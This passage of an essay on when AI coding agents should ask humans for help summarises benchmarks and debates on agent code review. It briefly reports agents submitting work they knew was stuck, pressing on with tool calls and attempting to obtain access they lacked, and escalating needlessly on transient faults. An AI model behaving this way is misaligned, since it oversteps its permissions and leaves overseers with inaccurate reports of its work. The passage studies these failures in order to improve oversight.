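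The best automatic decision includes any test or search the agents could run first. Looking for an answer in old tickets spares the human a question, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for this. If g is the probability that the records contain the answer, and f the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

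gf(1 − f)^k / (1 − g + g(1 − f)^k).

With g = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, so an agent that has found nothing in three attempts should probably stop searching.

### Do coding agents know when to ask?

Asking questions can help agents a great deal, but they seldom do it unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to remove detail from 500 real software issues. A second model played a user who had the full text and could answer questions. When the prompt required agents to ask, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the shortened text alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full text.

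The agents in *Ambig-SWE* did not ask for clarification unless a prompt encouraged them to. Even then, most were poor at telling vague issues from clear ones, although Claude Sonnet 4 did so with 89% accuracy. The simulated user could also tell agents which files to edit, so not all of the gain came from clarifying what the user wanted.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks with several gaps each. Of the gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. A simulated human supplied the answer only if the agent asked about a specific gap. The table covers the 150 software tasks and counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

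| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it resolved | Share of questions about a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates how bad the agents are at asking, because tasks average 3.8 gaps and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. If an agent found each of four gaps with probability 0.8, it would find all four only 41% of the time. Still, no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps on software tasks. In some of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

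The skill seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised irrelevant ones, and it became better at both asking questions and solving tasks. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) uses a separate agent to detect missing information. Its system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

A useful question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld information from agents and supplied it at set points during tasks. On tasks that required external tools, information about the goal raised the success rate from 40% to 78% when supplied a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when supplied halfway through. Information about which data to use lost value more slowly. These results come from at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

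The paper's figures don't fully support the claim in its abstract that an answer arriving after the halfway point is worse than none. On coding tasks, information about constraints that arrived 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two that asked did so almost halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

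An agent shouldn't ask its questions before it has explored at all, because many gaps appear only once it has looked around. On the database tasks in *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore but only 11% from the task description alone. *SWE-Clar* (2026), another benchmark, sensibly lets the agent inspect the files while it questions a simulated client, but doesn't let it write the software until the questions are over. A review loop could likewise settle disputes about purpose before the implementer revises anything.

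Agents also need a permitted way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put obstacles such as read-only files into repair tasks. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had enough evidence of this after about 7.5 steps on average, but they then made another 39 tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. When agents had a tool for escalating to a human and instructions to use it, that share was 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request, such as an attempt to obtain access the agent didn't have, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

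The tool also led to some needless escalations. In ten runs, agents gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely used the tool at all, so Chen and colleagues added a program that watched for signs of a persistent obstacle and prompted the model to review its options. On a separate set of tasks, this raised its escalation rate from 16% to 43%. These obstacles were technical faults, not disputes over review comments, but the same approach would suit a review loop. A program outside the agents could call a human when the loop appears stuck, for example when a finding keeps coming back.

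### How much time disputes take

Suppose a team's agents open 200 pull requests a week, 10% of them lead to a dispute that needs a human, and each dispute takes 10 minutes. Settling the disputes would take 3 hours 20 minutes a week. Spending 10 minutes on every pull request would take more than 33 hours, most of one person's working week.

Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* cites research showing that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review. In a 40-hour week that is 4 to 6 hours, so one person could handle the disputes in the time a developer already spends on review. But if both the number of pull requests and the share in dispute doubled, the time needed for disputes would quadruple to more than 13 hours a week.

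Poor questions have a similar effect. On the software tasks in *HiL-Bench*, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were about a real gap. At that rate, a person would have to answer about 76 questions to settle 20 real disputes. At 10 minutes each, they would take almost 13 hours. The irrelevant ones might take less time, but each would still interrupt other work.

The 10% is an assumption, and no published figure measures quite the same thing. Cloudflare engineers forced an approval on 0.6% of merge requests, and developers in the CodeRabbit study referred to a colleague 7.3% of the comments they answered. A team should count its own disputes before deciding how many people to make available.

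### What the message should contain

A person should be able to answer an escalation without rereading the whole review. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to assess 3,149 of their agents' requests for help, and it judged that 74% gave the recipient enough information to act on. Almost all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own requests highest (92%), so the scores may be biased even though it didn't know which model had written each request.

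The following invented message is about the gift-card dispute:

```
Question:     Does a gift card in the cart count toward the 50-euro
              threshold for free delivery?
For:          the owner of the delivery rules
Example:      a 30-euro book and a 25-euro gift card sent by email

Implementer:  Yes. The rule covers "orders of 50 euros or more", and
              this order comes to 55 euros.
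Reviewer:     No. The same 25 euros would help a second order reach
              the threshold when somebody spends the card.
Evidence:     The specification, tests and issue tracker do not
              mention buying gift cards.

Option A counts the card, so this order ships free, and the shop may lose a second fee later. Option B leaves the card out. The customer then pays 5 euros for delivery on a 55-euro order, so the checkout needs an explanation.

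Done:         The gift-card page is finished and its tests pass.
Not tested:   Delivery fees for carts that contain a gift card.
Default:      With no answer by noon on Thursday, gift cards stay off
              sale. The rest of the change can merge.
Record in:    Specification, section 4, plus a test of the example.
```

The message opens with a question that requires a single decision. It then gives an example to make the question concrete and lists each option with its main drawback. It doesn't recommend an option, because a recommendation would make it easier for the human to approve without reading.

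If the person doesn't reply, the default action should be easy to reverse and should leave the question open. If the implementer's version went live whenever nobody replied, the agents would gain the authority to decide just because a person was away. For a less important question that the agents may settle themselves, their best guess is a reasonable default.

### While the question waits

The disputed code should stay as it is until the human answers, but other work can continue. The implementer can fix findings that nobody disputes, or write tests that would be valid under either answer. It can also keep looking for the missing information and withdraw the question if it finds it. In Wang and colleagues' model, withdrawing a question in time spares the human the effort of answering, though not the notification.

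An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, because the human can answer while the agent works. If it asks only after finishing everything else, it has nothing to do while it waits.

When several agents share one human, the order of their questions also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task separately can't always give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that human answers are always right and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, but a real team can't count on either assumption.

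### Recording the answer

If the answer is recorded only in one pull request's discussion, the next reviewer may raise the same question. A decision about what the product does belongs in the specification, with a test where possible. Bondarchuk's loop, for example, ended once he corrected the specification. A decision about how to write code belongs in the style guide or the agents' instructions. If someone accepts a risk, the record should include their name, the reason and a date to reconsider it.

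An agent can draft the new rule, but the person who made the decision should approve the wording in case the agent has summarised the decision too broadly, for example by extending a ruling on gift cards to discount coupons. In *SWE-Clar*, a supervising agent similarly checks that each of the simulated client's replies is accurate and stays within the scope of the question.

Recorded answers also go out of date. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* is a benchmark for coding assistants that adapt to a user over several sessions. A commenter on its web page asks for a way to stop these assistants from applying old preferences to new problems. A review loop has the same problem if it treats an old exception as a permanent rule.

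### How much should humans still review?

Monperrus argues that checks by agents should replace mandatory human review. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance and creates a bottleneck. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. For other changes, a person would read a summary of what the agents agreed on and step in only if the agents reported uncertainty or the change crossed a risk threshold.

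The bottleneck argument is strong, as the 33 hours in the earlier calculation suggest. There is also some field evidence of strain. Zhong and colleagues found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review.

The evidence that reviewers rubber-stamp changes, approving them without proper examination, is weaker. Monperrus cites an article from 2015, before coding agents existed. It is plausible that people approve long, tidy diffs too easily, and most respondents in the LeadDev survey said they don't understand every detail of AI-generated code. Neither source measures how often tired reviewers approve faulty code from agents.

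Monperrus's alternative also has a weak point, because it relies on agents to report their own uncertainty, and in *HiL-Bench* agents missed most of the gaps on software tasks. A summary of what the agents agreed on would also have hidden the false consensus that Qiu and Gill found. Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, but the same model can find different bugs each time it reviews the same change. Much of his evidence of agents' ability comes from benchmarks in which they write fixes, and he acknowledges that researchers still need a controlled comparison of agents and humans as reviewers.

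Danjou also leaves the search for bugs to agents, but he does a final check of every change himself. He checks whether the change fits what the company knows but never wrote down, and no longer reads each line. He settles disputes only where another person has left a comment, which he takes as a sign of undocumented context. He admits that he can't prove his review agents catch more than he would alone. A team that waited for a human comment before stepping in would miss arguments between agents that no other person had read, so this rule depends on the final check.

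Another position is that tests, type checkers, benchmarks and reviewers should send bad code back to the implementer first, so that a person reads only the finished change. Engineers call this backpressure, after systems in which an overloaded component makes its supplier slow down. It saves people from relaying feedback between machines, and tests can be repeated without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But automated checks can't reveal that everyone misunderstood the task, and the final human review still takes more time as the number of changes grows.

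*Why both sides are wrong about human-in-the-loop*, by the maker of a code-checking tool, recommends keeping a human check after every change, but without a review of every line. The person would try the feature and consider whether it fits the product's direction. This could catch mistakes about the feature's purpose that no test covers, but at 10 minutes per change it would take the same 33 hours.

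Practitioners seem to care more about whether someone answers for a change than about who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests outright, but their willingness to review one depended on a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence that the change works and a person who would take responsibility for it after the merge. These findings reflect what respondents said they would do rather than observed behavior.

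A team could combine these positions by sending humans the disputes that its written rules reserve for them, along with a random sample of changes that the agents approved without argument. Reviewing ten of these changes a week at 10 minutes each would raise the earlier total from 200 minutes to 300, or 5 hours. The sample would show how often the agents fail to ask questions they should have. To check for rubber-stamping, the team could also add a few old disputes whose answers it already knows and count how often people get them wrong. This measured error rate would replace the invented value of e in the escalation rule.
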